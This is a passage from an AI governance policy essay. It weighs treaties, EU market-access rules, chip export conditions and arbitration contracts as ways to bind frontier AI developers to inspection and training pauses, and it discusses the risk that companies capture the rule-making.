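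Treaties are also slow. Amodei (2026) complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI may change completely. A treaty has to pass through many legislatures. The working group on business and human rights has spent more than a decade on its treaty text. But the Anti-Bribery Convention took effect only about fourteen months after states signed it, because the main exporting countries wanted it. The delay comes mostly from disagreement, so a serious accident that frightened both the US and Chinese governments could shorten it a great deal.

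Only states control territory and chips. This objection rules out the version that binds only companies, but not the combined version, which uses the state's power and adds a duty on the company for when the state fails to use that power.

Alvarez feared that companies that owe duties may also gain influence over the rules, and AI developers already have unusual access. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, describes OpenAI's chief executive asking governments for global standards. OpenAI had released its own standards two days earlier, as Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*. Responding to Amodei's plan, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He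 also notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing down.

The dispute over perplexity shows how this influence could work. A developer whose models rely most on reinforcement learning would reach a limit on loss later than its rivals, so the choice of measure affects which company has to stop first. Negotiators need data that only the companies have, but they can require every developer to hand over the same data, publish it where security allows, and leave the choice of measure to people whom the companies do not pay. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI itself called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems, though the company did not yet know how to design it.

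### Market access, chips and contracts

Some designs would bind developers without first settling whether a treaty can. Like seabed mining contracts, they attach duties to something the company wants.

The European Union already imposes duties directly on AI developers as a condition of access to its market. Under its AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has extra duties if the model poses a systemic risk, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to the model for its own evaluation, fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and order it to withdraw the model. These rules apply to American developers that offer models in the EU, even without the US government's consent.

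The weakness is that the company can train a model first and decide later whether to sell it in Europe. If it keeps the model for its own research, these rules may never apply, although that research could be the most dangerous work. A group of countries could close this gap by barring every model from a developer that trains any model without inspection. The developer would then have to give up all its sales in those countries to keep one training run secret. The home state might retaliate with tariffs or challenge the rule under trade law, so the group would need a large market and the resolve to keep the rule in place.

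Chips give more control over training itself. Scher and colleagues note that frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Exporting governments could sell them only to data centres whose operators accept international inspectors and agree to pause a training run when told to. An operator that broke this agreement would lose its licence and its supply of new chips. These conditions would bind operators even in states that had never joined an AI treaty. They would apply to developers in the United States only if Congress or the president imposed them at home, and they would become less effective as China made more of its own chips.

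A contract is the quickest option. After the Rana Plaza collapse, more than 200 clothing brands signed an agreement with trade unions to pay for safety at their Bangladeshi suppliers, with independent inspectors and binding arbitration. The unions brought two brands to arbitration, and both settled, one for more than $2 million. AI developers could turn the White House accord into a similar contract by naming an inspectorate that can take a signatory to arbitration and depositing money that a company would forfeit if it started a run without a certificate. Courts in most countries would enforce an arbitration award for that money.

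Governments would probably still have to help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful ways of coordinating are legally difficult without government support. The clothing brands also had customers who could shame them into signing, while an AI developer that refused to sign might take customers from those that did. A contract among five companies would therefore last only as long as each believed that neither the others nor the developers outside it were getting too far ahead.
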